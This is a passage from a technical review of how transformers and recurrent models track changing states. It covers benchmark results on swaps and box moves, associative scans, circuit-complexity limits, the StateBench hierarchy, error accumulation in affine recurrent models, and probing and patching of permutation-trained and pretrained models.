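For each experiment, Rezaee and colleagues sampled 50 sequences of ten updates and asked a question after every step, including before the first. The prompt contained one solved example. They ran each model with and without a request to write out its reasoning, and compared the results with a "stateless" baseline that answers from the initial state. These are the HandSwap results without that request, in per cent:

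| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 62 | 45 | 25 | 27 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100 | 66 | 49 | 39 | 35 | 37 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 50 | 44 | 32 | 50 | 28 | 42 | 30 | 32 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 100 | 58 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
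| Stateless baseline | 100 | 35 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 40 | 31 | 34 | 30 | 29 | 34 |

Llama 3 70B is 100% accurate after one swap, 58% accurate after two and close to chance from three onwards. The independent-error model fails badly here because, with *p* = 1 after one swap, it predicts no decline.

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that the models, even those that fail on longer sequences, generally beat the stateless baseline and so follow the state to some extent. For HandSwap without written reasoning, this is clear only when there are one or two swaps. On 50 questions, a model guessing among three options will usually score between about 20% and 46%. After three or more swaps, every score falls in this range except those of GPT-4o and two isolated scores for Llama 3 8B.

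Accuracy was much higher on the boxes task, where the closely related Llama-3.1-70B still got 72% right after three updates. The two tests differ in scoring, prompts and model versions, but also in the information each update gives. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" names the object, while "Person A swaps hands with Person B" doesn't, so the effect of the second swap depends on the result of the first.

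A variant of LinearWorld also suggests that the kind of update matters more than the number. Instead of swapping places, people moved a stated number of units to the left or right. Rezaee and colleagues asked only about pairs whose final order differed from their starting order. Llama 3 70B, when not asked to reason, scored between 88% and 100% after one to ten moves. With swaps, it scored between 42% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. A model can find a person's final position by adding that person's moves to the starting point, in any order and without tracking the other people. Models did often group the moves by person in their written answers. A model can also make a small mistake in the sum and still answer correctly, because the mistake may not change the order of the two people.

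Asking only about changed pairs showed that some apparent tracking was a shortcut. After one swap in the three-person version, Llama 3 70B got 82% right on random pairs but 48% on changed pairs. Adding two more people didn't lower its accuracy on random pairs, probably because the swaps more often left the queried pair in its original order. Llama 3 8B scored only 46% on LinearWorld before any swap, so its flat curve near 50% doesn't measure the effect of updates.

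In Lights, each switch sets a light to a fixed value regardless of its previous value, so ten updates don't form a chain of ten dependent steps. Only the last press that affects the room matters. Four of the five switches affect any given room, so if the presses are random, the final press alone determines the answer 80% of the time, and one of the final two does so 96% of the time. When Llama 3 70B wasn't asked to reason, its accuracy still fell from 96% after one press to 88% after five and 68% after ten. Most of this decline can't come from a growing chain of dependent steps. The model may instead have had trouble finding the last relevant press in a longer list.

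GPT-4o stayed at 90% or above on all three tasks, but it often wrote out steps without being asked. The length of its answers correlated with the number of updates at 0.85 when it wasn't asked for steps and 0.91 when it was. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.79, and its HandSwap accuracy after five swaps rose from 32% to 82% when it had to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how many updates a model can combine in a single pass through its layers.

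## How many updates, and of what kind, a fixed network can combine

Without intermediate text, a transformer can carry out no more dependent steps than it has layers, however many updates it has to process. The most direct method computes each state from the previous state and the next update, *s<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x<sub>t</sub>*), using one layer per update. As Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, *s<sub>t</sub>* must be computed in a higher layer than *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. With this method, a hundred updates would need a hundred layers, more than GPT-3's 96.

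The depth at which a model computes a state can also cause errors before the layers run out. Mozer and colleagues describe an experiment with Gemma 2 9B on a text in which Fred takes a day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. At the word "bank", the deep layers represented a river bank, while the shallow layers still held a mixture of the river and financial meanings. The shallow layers at later words couldn't access the resolved meaning (a lost state, in the terms used earlier), and the model made errors when asked about a cash machine.

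### Combining updates in pairs

A model doesn't have to start from the initial state and work forward. It can first combine the updates with each other. Two updates in a row amount to one larger update, and for any three updates

$$(u_1 u_2)\,u_3 = u_1\,(u_2 u_3)$$

Grouping the updates differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in order. This property, associativity, lets a network combine many neighbouring pairs at the same time.

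Applied one at a time to A B C, the permutations 213, 132, 213, 132 give B A C, B C A, C B A and finally C A B. Combining them in pairs takes two rounds instead of four steps. In the first round, 213 followed by 132 gives 312, which moves the first object to the end. Both pairs are the same, so the second round combines 312 with 312 to give 231, which turns A B C into C A B.

With 100 updates, the number of pieces falls from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven rounds. An *associative scan* does this for every position in the text at once. Let *c<sub>t</sub>*<sup>(*k*)</sup> be the combined update that position *t* holds after round *k*, starting from the single update *u<sub>t</sub>*. Then

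$$c_t^{(k)} = c_{t-2^{k-1}}^{(k-1)}\; c_t^{(k-1)}$$

and a position with nothing that far back keeps what it has. The 100th position covers the following updates:

| After round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates covered | 99–100 | 97–100 | 93–100 | 85–100 | 69–100 | 37–100 | 1–100 |

This works with a decoder-only transformer's attention because each position needs no information from later positions. If one layer carries out one round, seven layers are enough for 100 updates, ten for 1,000 and twenty for a million. A real model also needs some layers to turn sentences into updates and to produce the answer.

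Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can run such a scan for any system with a finite number of states. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the width of the feedforward networks grows with the square of the number of states. A network of this size is practical for the 120 orders of five objects. In the boxes task, the instructions move each object without regard to the others, so a model can track nine separate locations with eight possibilities each (seven boxes or absent). It doesn't need to treat each of the 8⁹ ≈ 134 million possible arrangements as a separate state.

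Handling long blocks of updates in one layer isn't a good alternative. Ten layers could cover 100 updates if each handled ten, but unless a layer exploited the structure of the problem, it would have to distinguish every possible block. With six possible updates, there are 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million blocks of ten.

Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers with far fewer layers than updates learned to combine the updates through ordinary training. These transformers often failed on sequence lengths not in the training data, and recurrent networks did better when supervision was limited.

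### Testing the layer count with boxes

*Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* gives a matching lower bound. If a layer can follow only one link from a state to the state before it, a chain of *n* updates needs at least ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ layers, which is again seven for 100 updates. The assumption fails for some problems, such as computing whether a light is on, where a single layer can count all the flips at once without following a chain.

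The paper tested the bound by training small transformers on two tasks. In the first, numbers point to other numbers in chains of up to 15 links, which should take four layers. The second uses boxes with 1 to 31 operations, where every move has the form "move the contents", and the model has to get all the boxes right. By the formula, 31 updates should take five layers. The figures are percentages correct:

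| Model | Chains of numbers | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 49.9 | |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 77.6 | 58.8 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 90.9 | 84.8 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 98.5 | 94.3 |
| Transformer, 5 layers | 100 | 97.0 |
| Modified attention, 1 layer | 100 | |
| Modified attention, 2 layers | | 99.1 |

The results fit the formula but don't clearly confirm it, because accuracy on the boxes rises gradually instead of jumping at the fifth layer. A jump was unlikely in this test, since only about a fifth of the scenarios had 16 or more operations and no object takes part in every operation.

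The modified attention in the last two rows lets one layer follow a whole chain. If **A** is the table of attention weights between positions, then **A**² gives the connections through one intermediate position, **A**³ through two, and so on. The new layer adds them all up, giving longer paths less weight:

$$\mathbf{Y} = (1-\gamma)\left(\mathbf{A} + \gamma\mathbf{A}^2 + \gamma^2\mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots\right)\mathbf{V} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{A}\,(\mathbf{I} - \gamma\mathbf{A})^{-1}\,\mathbf{V}$$

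**V** holds the information that attention copies from each position, and the experiments set γ to 0.9. The layer suits operations such as "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", where the new state refers back to an earlier one. On a version of the task with 32 operations that often named the objects, two layers with the modification scored 70.6%, compared with 45.1% for two ordinary layers and 84.6% for five. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned with the new attention predicted the next word in ordinary text slightly less well than one fine-tuned without it (perplexity 21.46 against 20.15, lower is better).

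### What the circuit results prove

A scan's depth still grows with the text, though slowly. Whether a transformer of fixed depth could handle permutations of any length is a question about circuits, meaning networks of simple logic gates. Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. Their size may grow only polynomially with the input, but a gate can read any number of inputs and check whether at least *k* of them are 1.
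- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, using gates that read two inputs each.

A transformer resembles the first kind of circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer gathers information from the whole text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal showed earlier that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰. Composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning every problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. Merrill and colleagues therefore conclude that no fixed transformer can compose such permutations correctly at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

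Five is the smallest number of objects whose permutations do not form a *solvable* (or *soluble*) system, meaning one that breaks down into counters. With three objects, for example, every rearrangement is a rotation, possibly combined with a reversal. A network can track whether the number of reversals is odd or even and add up the rotations, changing their direction whenever the order is reversed. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with constant depth is enough for solvable systems.

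The impossibility result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the number of digits in the model's arithmetic grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Finally, it requires the model to be right on every sequence, of any length, without writing intermediate steps.

The result therefore has almost no bearing on a short chain in a deep model. It gives no length at which a particular model must fail, and a model of GPT-3's depth could combine about 1,000 updates if it used only ten of its 96 layers for a scan. It also does not explain the HandSwap results, where Llama 3 70B fell to near chance after three swaps. Only three people take part, so the problem is soluble, and a scan over three swaps and the starting state takes two rounds. The failure must come from what the model learned or how it used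 what it learned.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three systems that each had 60 elements and differed only in structure. The simplest was addition modulo 60, and another was the non-soluble set of even permutations of five objects. Transformers did worse than simple recurrent networks on the easier systems too, so failure in training is weak evidence that a model has reached a theoretical limit.

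### Four kinds of update

The distinction between soluble and non-soluble problems is too coarse for most texts. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides updates into four levels, using variable assignments in a program as examples. The table adds examples from the tests described earlier.

| Level | Code | What fixes the final value | Earlier example |
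|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (*r-trivial*) | `let x = 4` | The only value written | A box no instruction touches |
| Overwrite by value (*aperiodic*) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The last value written | The switches in Lights |
| Self-referential change (*soluble*) | `x = x + 5` | Every change since the last overwrite | A light switch that flips |
| Swap by reference (*general finite*) | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Changes to other variables too, in order | Swaps of five balls |

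The levels are based on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite system of updates can be broken into a chain of simple components. At the second level, each component stores only the last value written. The third level adds counters that wrap around, and the fourth adds components that cannot be reduced to counters.

The hierarchy helps explain why GPT-3.5 did much worse on the boxes task when instructions moved a box's contents without naming the objects. In the basic task, an instruction such as "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" overwrites the apple's location, so the last instruction about the apple determines where it is. Instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1" can swap the contents of two boxes. If Box 2 is empty, three of them (0 to 2, 1 to 0, 2 to 1) swap the contents of Boxes 0 and 1. With seven boxes, this variant reaches the fourth level, while the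 basic task stays at the second.

Which levels a transformer can solve at every text length depends partly on its numerical precision. If every calculation uses a fixed number of digits, ordinary attention can solve essentially only the first level. More precision inside the attention sum adds part of the second. If an idealised transformer's precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length and it attends only to the best-matching positions, it can solve exactly the first three levels, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Overwriting is difficult because attention has to pick the latest write over all earlier ones. Its scores therefore have to rise with position, and with too few digits the scores of neighbouring positions eventually round to the same number.

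### How recurrent models carry a state forward

A recurrent model stores its state in a vector or matrix and updates it at every token, so the chain of updates runs along the text instead of up the layers. Mozer and colleagues point out that repeating a transformer's layers in a loop doesn't achieve this, because each new state still has to sit higher than the last.

*Gated DeltaNet* is a recurrent design that some language models mix with attention. Its state is a matrix **S**, which works like a table of values filed under keys:

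$$\mathbf{S}_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{S}_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\mathbf{k}\mathbf{v}^\top, \qquad \text{where } \mathbf{M} = \mathbf{I} - \beta\,\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^\top$$

The key **k** is a vector of length 1, **v** is the new value, α sets how much old content fades, and β sets how strong the write is. With α = β = 1, the update replaces whatever the table holds under **k** with **v**, which is an overwrite by value.

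A swap needs a larger β. Set β = 2, **v** = 0 and **k** = (1, −1)/√2. Then

$$\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{I} - 2\,\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges the first two rows of the table. One version of Gated DeltaNet keeps β at or below 1, and another allows values up to 2. In theory, the version with the larger range can solve all four levels.

These updates are *affine*, meaning that the model multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a term, and neither the matrix nor the term depends on the old state. Two affine updates in a row combine into a single affine update, so an associative scan can process a long training text in parallel.

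Recurrence alone doesn't guarantee better state tracking. Merrill and colleagues proved that the recurrent models S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC⁰. Mamba multiplies its state by diagonal matrices, whose product is the same in any order, so a single layer can't record the order of swaps.

### Training on each level

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, tests the four levels with closely matched texts. Each text starts as a mixture of swaps and overwrites by value. A program makes the third-level version by replacing the copying steps of each swap with increments that wrap around. For the second level, it replaces those steps with direct assignments of the values they would have copied. For the first, it makes every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same.

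The texts use 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. By the algebra above, swaps among four or fewer variables generate a soluble group, so only the texts with 8 or 16 strictly need the fourth level.

The StateBench team trained six kinds of 275-million-parameter model on texts with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on texts with up to 64,000, 250 times the training maximum. The six were transformers with and without position encoding, the two versions of Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid of each version with attention.

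- The transformers learned the first two levels at the lengths they had trained on. Without position encoding, they got worse as soon as the texts grew longer. With a standard encoding called RoPE, they held up to roughly ten times the training length. They never fully learned the swaps, even at training lengths.
- The Gated DeltaNets generalised perfectly to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels. They also learned the swaps at training lengths. Beyond that, the version with the larger range of β lasted to roughly ten times the training length, while the other failed at once.
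- The hybrids behaved much like the Gated DeltaNet they contained.

The version with β at or below 1 succeeded on the third level, which was surprising because, according to earlier theory, it couldn't even track a light switch. That theory assumed exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a counterexample in which the model rounds every product to a multiple of 1/25. The same update then turns the state (9, 8)/25 into (10, 7)/25 and back, so the state shows whether the number of updates is odd or even. Without rounding, the second update would change nothing. The example proves that such a solution exists, but the trained models may not have found it.

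The team also measured *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median was 0.08 at the first two levels, 0.76 at the third and 0.75 at the fourth. Real Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark mostly had either very low or very high sensitivity, which suggests that the harder levels matter for understanding code. On swap problems, models did worse on the more sensitive texts. Sorting the training texts by sensitivity made almost no difference, except for a weak benefit to transformers with RoPE.

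### Errors that an affine update cannot remove

A recurrent model that can represent every state may still lose track of the current one, because the numbers it computes are never exact. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that affine models can't correct the errors that matter for tracking state.

Consider a sequence of updates that returns every state to itself, such as flipping a switch twice. Its combined effect on the model's vector is *F*(*h*) = *Ah* + *b*. If *c* and *c*′ are the vectors for "on" and "off", an exact model needs *F*(*c*) = *c* and *F*(*c*′) = *c*′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

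$$A\,(c - c') = c - c'$$

The update therefore leaves the difference between the two states unchanged. It also leaves an error in that direction unchanged, because the same matrix *A* acts on both. If *A* shrank the error, it would also bring the two states closer together. A nonlinear update such as tanh, which flattens large values, can move a slightly wrong vector back towards the nearest state while keeping the states apart.

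Small errors then add up. Suppose each repetition moves the vector from the correct state toward a wrong one by 0.1% of the distance between them. After 500 repetitions, the vector is halfway to the wrong state, and any further drift makes the network lose track of the correct one.

Chung and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence length at which the best two-layer model of each type scored at least 90%. A dash means the model never learned the task.

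| Model | Update | Light switch | Counting modulo 6 | Three-object permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | 60 | 60 | – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | affine | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | no recurrent state | 60 | 60 | – |

The tanh network reached 1,000 on every task with every random seed. The token-gated network reached 1,000 on permutations in one lucky run, but averaged 467 across three seeds. The light switch is an easy case for affine models, because each flip only changes the sign of an error and there are just two states to tell apart.

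The mechanism also implies that models should fail once the spread of vectors for one state is close to the distance between states. In the permutation runs, the time at which the spread passed half that distance correlated at 0.87 with the length at which accuracy failed (on logarithmic scales). The median model failed when the spread and the distance were almost equal. When the researchers added noise at step 20, the tanh network shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude, while Gated DeltaProduct, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, reduced it only to 0.44 of its original size.

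These results are hard to reconcile with StateBench, where Gated DeltaNet handled 64,000 assignments that included many increments. The StateBench models were larger and had to choose the correct final state from five options, which is easier than producing it. Rounding may also matter, because it isn't an affine operation and might correct a value that has drifted. The proof makes accumulated error a likely cause of failure in affine models, but it doesn't determine the length at which they fail.

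### Open and frontier models on the four levels

Models trained on general text did much worse than models trained on StateBench itself. The StateBench team tested Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, its hybrid counterpart with Gated DeltaNet layers, and several smaller models. Each had to choose among five final states, so guessing gives 20%. Even with the best of six text formats for each model, the scores were as follows:

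- On values written once, all did well except a 275-million-parameter transformer, which fell to chance on texts longer than those in its main training.
- With overwriting by value, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and every model got worse as texts grew.
- On swaps, every model was at chance at every length, including the hybrid, whose architecture can in theory solve them.

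Format alone could determine whether a model succeeded. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems about "magic numbers" hidden in prose, but near chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells.

The team also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final state rather than choose it from options. All four did well on the first two levels. On self-referential changes and swaps, they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero in this format.

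Judging from the benchmark's text lengths, inputs of that size contain several hundred to about 4,000 assignments. A scan over 4,000 updates needs 12 rounds, so the number of layers alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. The team doesn't report how much text these models wrote before answering, so we can't tell from the scores whether the errors arose in a single pass or during written reasoning.

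## What transformers trained on permutations learn, and where it stops working

A transformer has enough layers to combine a hundred updates in pairs, but it may not learn to do so. Li and colleagues looked for this method in small transformers they had trained on permutations. They generated a million different chains of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five, trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis.

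Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers and ordinary pretraining on text. Others use different sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, some of them with random starting weights. Each model went through the training chains 20 times and had to predict the order of the objects after every permutation. The training loss adds up the errors at all 100 positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=0}^{99} \log p(s_t \mid a_0 \ldots a_t)$$

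One chain therefore supplies 100 correct answers to learn from, including the easy ones after one or two permutations.

### Four candidate algorithms

Before examining the models, Li and colleagues listed four methods a transformer might use and worked out what probes and patches should show for each.

- The *sequential* algorithm applies one permutation per layer, from left to right.
- The *parallel* algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the chain. It is an option only for three objects, where counting reversals and rotations is enough.
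- The *associative* algorithm is the scan from the previous section, in which each layer doubles the number of permutations that a position has combined.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm computes one simple property of the answer, its parity, in the early layers and uses a scan for the rest.

The patching tests use pairs of chains that differ only in their first permutation, so they show how far that permutation's influence has travelled at each layer. In a scan over 64 permutations, only position 1 contains the first permutation at the start. The vector that will carry its influence to the final answer is at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two, and then positions 8, 16, 32 and 64. Restoring the clean vectors at positions 1 to 10 after the third layer brings back the clean answer, because the vector that matters is at position 8, but doing so after the fourth layer fails,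 because that vector is now at position 16.

| Algorithm | States a probe can read after layer *l* | Prefix that a patch must restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About the first *l* | One position longer with each layer |
| Parallel | All of them, from a fixed layer on | Jumps from the first position to the whole chain |
| Associative | The first 2<sup>*l*</sup> | Twice as long with each layer |
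| Parity-associative | The first 2<sup>*l*</sup>, but parity for all of them from an early layer on | Twice as long with each layer; for parity, the whole chain from an early layer on |

For chains of 100 permutations, an ideal scan would double the share of states a probe can read with each layer, from 2% after layer 1 to 64% after layer 6, and reach 100% after layer 7. The sequential algorithm would reach only about 7% after layer 7 and about 12% after the last layer of Pythia-160M.

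### Parity and the rest of the state

Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps of two objects. Its *parity* is odd if the number of swaps is odd, and even otherwise. For example, 213 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 312 takes two, so it is even. Of the other four permutations of three objects, 123 and 231 are even, and 132 and 321 are odd.

The parity of a chain depends only on how many odd permutations it contains. The chain 213, 132, 312, 213 has three, so its result, 132, is odd. The count is the same whatever sequence the permutations come in, so parity is the light-switch problem again, and a few layers can solve it for all 100 permutations at once. Knowing the parity leaves three of the six possible orders for three items, or 60 of 120 for five.

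The model still has to work out the rest, which Li and colleagues call the *parity complement*. With three objects, this can be which of three pairs contains the order, for example {123, 213}, {312, 132} or {231, 321}. Each pair has one even and one odd order, so the pair and the parity together identify the order.

Complements are awkward to combine. The permutation 312 followed by 123 gives 312, while 312 followed by 213 gives 321. Although 123 and 213 belong to the same pair, the results belong to different pairs. A scan over pairs alone would therefore give wrong results, so the model has to use parity again at each step. This may be one reason parity-based models are less reliable. Li and colleagues leave open how the models combine complements, but suspect a brittle method that relies on rules of thumb or memorisation.

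### Evidence from patches and probes

With both three and five objects, some of the trained models matched the associative pattern and the others matched the parity-associative pattern. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce models that matched different patterns. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. They also found no evidence of the parallel algorithm, even with three objects.

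Patching distinguishes the two kinds of model most clearly when the clean and corrupted answers have opposite parity. In an associative model, the prefix that a patch must restore grows at the same rate whether or not the parities match. In a parity-based model, restoring a prefix in the earliest layers gives an answer with the clean parity. From around layers 3 to 5, the same patch gives an answer with the wrong parity, because the final position has already taken its parity from the corrupted chain. In the middle layers, the patch can still move the rest of the answer towards the clean order. Parity therefore has a causal effect on the answer in these models, separate from that of the complement.

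Two further tests replaced vectors with zeros. In the early layers, zeroing the vector at any single position seriously hurt performance. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were further and further apart. In the deepest layers, zeroing any single position made little difference, because the final position, which the test left intact, already held the necessary information.

Linear probing placed each model in the same group as patching did. In both groups, the share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Short chains became readable in early layers, and longer ones only in deeper layers. In parity-based models with three objects, a probe at around the second layer assigned the correct order a probability of about one third, which is the highest possible when only the parity is known.

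This delay follows from how a scan works. After three layers, an ideal scan has combined permutations 93 to 100 at the last position. The vector there represents how those permutations rearrange the objects, but the order after permutation 92 has to come from another position. A probe for the current order should therefore fail at this point even if the model has made no mistake. With only five permutations, three layers would have been enough to compute the complete answer. A probe at a middle layer can thus suggest that the model has lost track of the order in a long chain when it is only partway through computing it.

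Conversely, a linear probe can miss information that is present, as happened with parity. In some associative models, parity was not linearly readable at any layer, although the final order, which determines parity, was readable. In others, parity was linearly readable only at the last layer.

Li and colleagues also scored each attention head by the share of chain lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the top three heads in a parity-based model scored 90.1%, 86.4% and 67.1%, while no head in the associative model scored above 3.3%. With five objects, the top scores were 83.6% for the parity-based model and 5.9% for the associative one. Attention in associative models instead formed a tree-like pattern, in which deeper layers attended to positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps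 because several trees for different positions overlapped.

The patterns were consistent across examples. Retraining the probes on ten different subsets of the data changed their accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Still, Li and colleagues describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. The real computation is probably messier than either idealised algorithm.

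### The cutoff and the errors beyond it

Li and colleagues measured each model's *cutoff length*, the number of permutations at which its accuracy drops below 98%. The models were perfectly accurate up to roughly 100 permutations, the length of their training chains, and accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

Independent errors don't explain this, because 98% accuracy at length 100 would then become 96% at length 200. A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain it either, because doubling the chain from 100 to 200 adds only one round to a scan, and Pythia-160M has 12 layers. But the trained models may use their layers less efficiently than an ideal scan and have none to spare. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* describes failures at lengths outside the training data as earlier work's main evidence that transformers track state poorly.

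The two types of model make different errors beyond the cutoff. In associative models, parity and the full order have the same cutoff. In parity-based models, the cutoff for parity is much longer, so over a range of lengths their wrong answers still have the correct parity. If such a model had no information beyond parity, it would be choosing from half of the possible orders. It would be right a third of the time with three objects and one time in 60 with five, twice as often as by guessing. A model can therefore score slightly above chance by tracking only one feature of the state.

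Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer chains than parity-based models did. They also learned faster and reached a lower loss. The difference appeared early when Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each chain, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. All five mastered chains of 25, but only the two that later became associative, and not the three that became parity-based, could already extend what they had learned to chains of 50.

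These results also suggest that when a model gets a long chain wrong, the most likely reason is that it never computed the final order. After 150 permutations, the correct order from permutation 50 is still there at position 50, since later text can't change it. But the order after permutation 150 has to be computed at position 150, because no earlier position has access to the whole chain. The parity errors support this explanation, since the models get the easily computed part of the answer right and the part that needs a long scan wrong. It is still possible that the models compute the final order but fail to read it out, or that the order appears in a middle layer and then disappears. Li and colleagues' probes by length stop at 100 permutations, so they show how the models succeed but not why they fail on longer chains.

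### What determines the algorithm

A parity-based model first learns to get parity right for chains of all lengths up to 100, and only then learns the full order. An associative model improves on both together, beginning with short chains. Because this difference shows up early, Li and colleagues sorted most of their models by accuracy curves after 10,000 training steps, about one and a half passes through the data. The comparisons between kinds of model therefore rest on those curves rather than on a full set of probes and patches for every run.

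Architecture and starting weights mattered much more than size:

| Model | Start | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pretrained or random | About half associative, half parity-based |
| Pythia | Pretrained on text | Associative |
| Pythia | Random | Parity-based |

The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode position and whether attention and the feedforward network run in sequence or in parallel. The experiments don't show which difference is responsible.

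Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained a model to predict only the parity of each chain, it went on to learn the parity-based algorithm, even if it was a pretrained Pythia that would normally have learned the associative one. Adding a loss that made parity readable at an early layer had the same effect.

To get the opposite result, they generated documents in which the six permutations served as words and each of four "topics" favoured some of them. Predicting the next word in these documents doesn't require composing permutations, but models that started from random weights and learned this task first always went on to learn the associative method. A second set of topics gave the same result. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect, so some statistical structure in the text seems to be necessary, though it is unclear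 why it discourages the use of parity. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) quotes Belinda Li's view that models which adopt a rule of thumb early in training build it into their later method. This view fits the parity-first experiments better than the topic experiments.

### From permutations to ordinary language models

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues explicitly train their models to output the intermediate states. Ordinary text rarely gives the complete state after every change; a recipe, for example, doesn't list the contents of every bowl after each step. This difference in training could determine the result.

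*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns permutations into records of a Python session. The commands shuffle the values of variables, some lines print a value, and the model learns by predicting the next token. Transformers learned the task only when the records revealed the state densely. Only a version of DeltaNet, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, with the larger range of β learned it reliably. In the trained network, a single head consistently set β to 2, the value at which an update can perform a swap.

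The evidence from an English version of the three-object task is more mixed. Li and colleagues replaced the digits with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and trained Pythia to predict only the final order, at the last full stop. The probes and patches again pointed to an associative method, so training on an answer after every update isn't always necessary. However, the pretrained model showed signs of using parity, and the one with random starting weights looked more associative, the reverse of the usual result with digits. Li and colleagues show only one model of each kind, and because the instructions vary in length, a patch didn't always cover the same number of updates in both chains. The pretrained model also computed the order in much earlier layers, possibly using abilities it had learned from ordinary text.

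MIT suggests that fine-tuning a much larger model such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results, since size made little difference. This extrapolates from small models and applies only to models that receive this training. When pretrained models answered questions about boxes, Tang and colleagues saw them gather the relevant information at the last token and found no state being built up step by step.

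## How pretrained language models assemble a state when asked

Unlike the permutation models of Li and colleagues, pretrained language models have had little training on texts that give the state after every update. Tang and colleagues looked inside CodeLlama-13B to see whether it combines the updates only once the text names a box. They repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

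The prompts contain only the scenario and end with "Box 1 contains the", so the queried box is never empty. The circuit experiments and most interventions used only texts where the model's first predicted object was correct. After one update, CodeLlama usually names a correct object first but often gets the full list wrong, so these experiments are better evidence of how it finds an object than of how it completes a list.

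### Probes for one box and for all seven

Tang and colleagues also trained a third set of probes, the *mention* probes, on the same vectors as the local and global probes, taken at "the", the last token before the answer. In the opening example, the mention probes should mark all nine objects that the text names, including the jar, while the local probes should mark only the peach, the watch and the apple. Comparing the sets helps separate information about an object's location from information that the text mentioned it.

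In CodeLlama, the global probes' non-trivial accuracy stayed below 0.3, while the local probes came close to 0.9. The global probes also did badly in Llama-3.1-70B. At the point where these models answer, a linear probe can therefore recover much more about the queried box than about the whole scene.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, however, because a local probe that always answers "absent" would score at least 6/7, or 86%, if the questions covered all boxes equally. (Excluding empty boxes lowers this somewhat.) Recall and precision are more informative here. The table gives them for local probes at three places in the text, in per cent:

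| Where the probe reads | Model | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", just before the answer | CodeLlama 13B | 89 | 63 | 57 |
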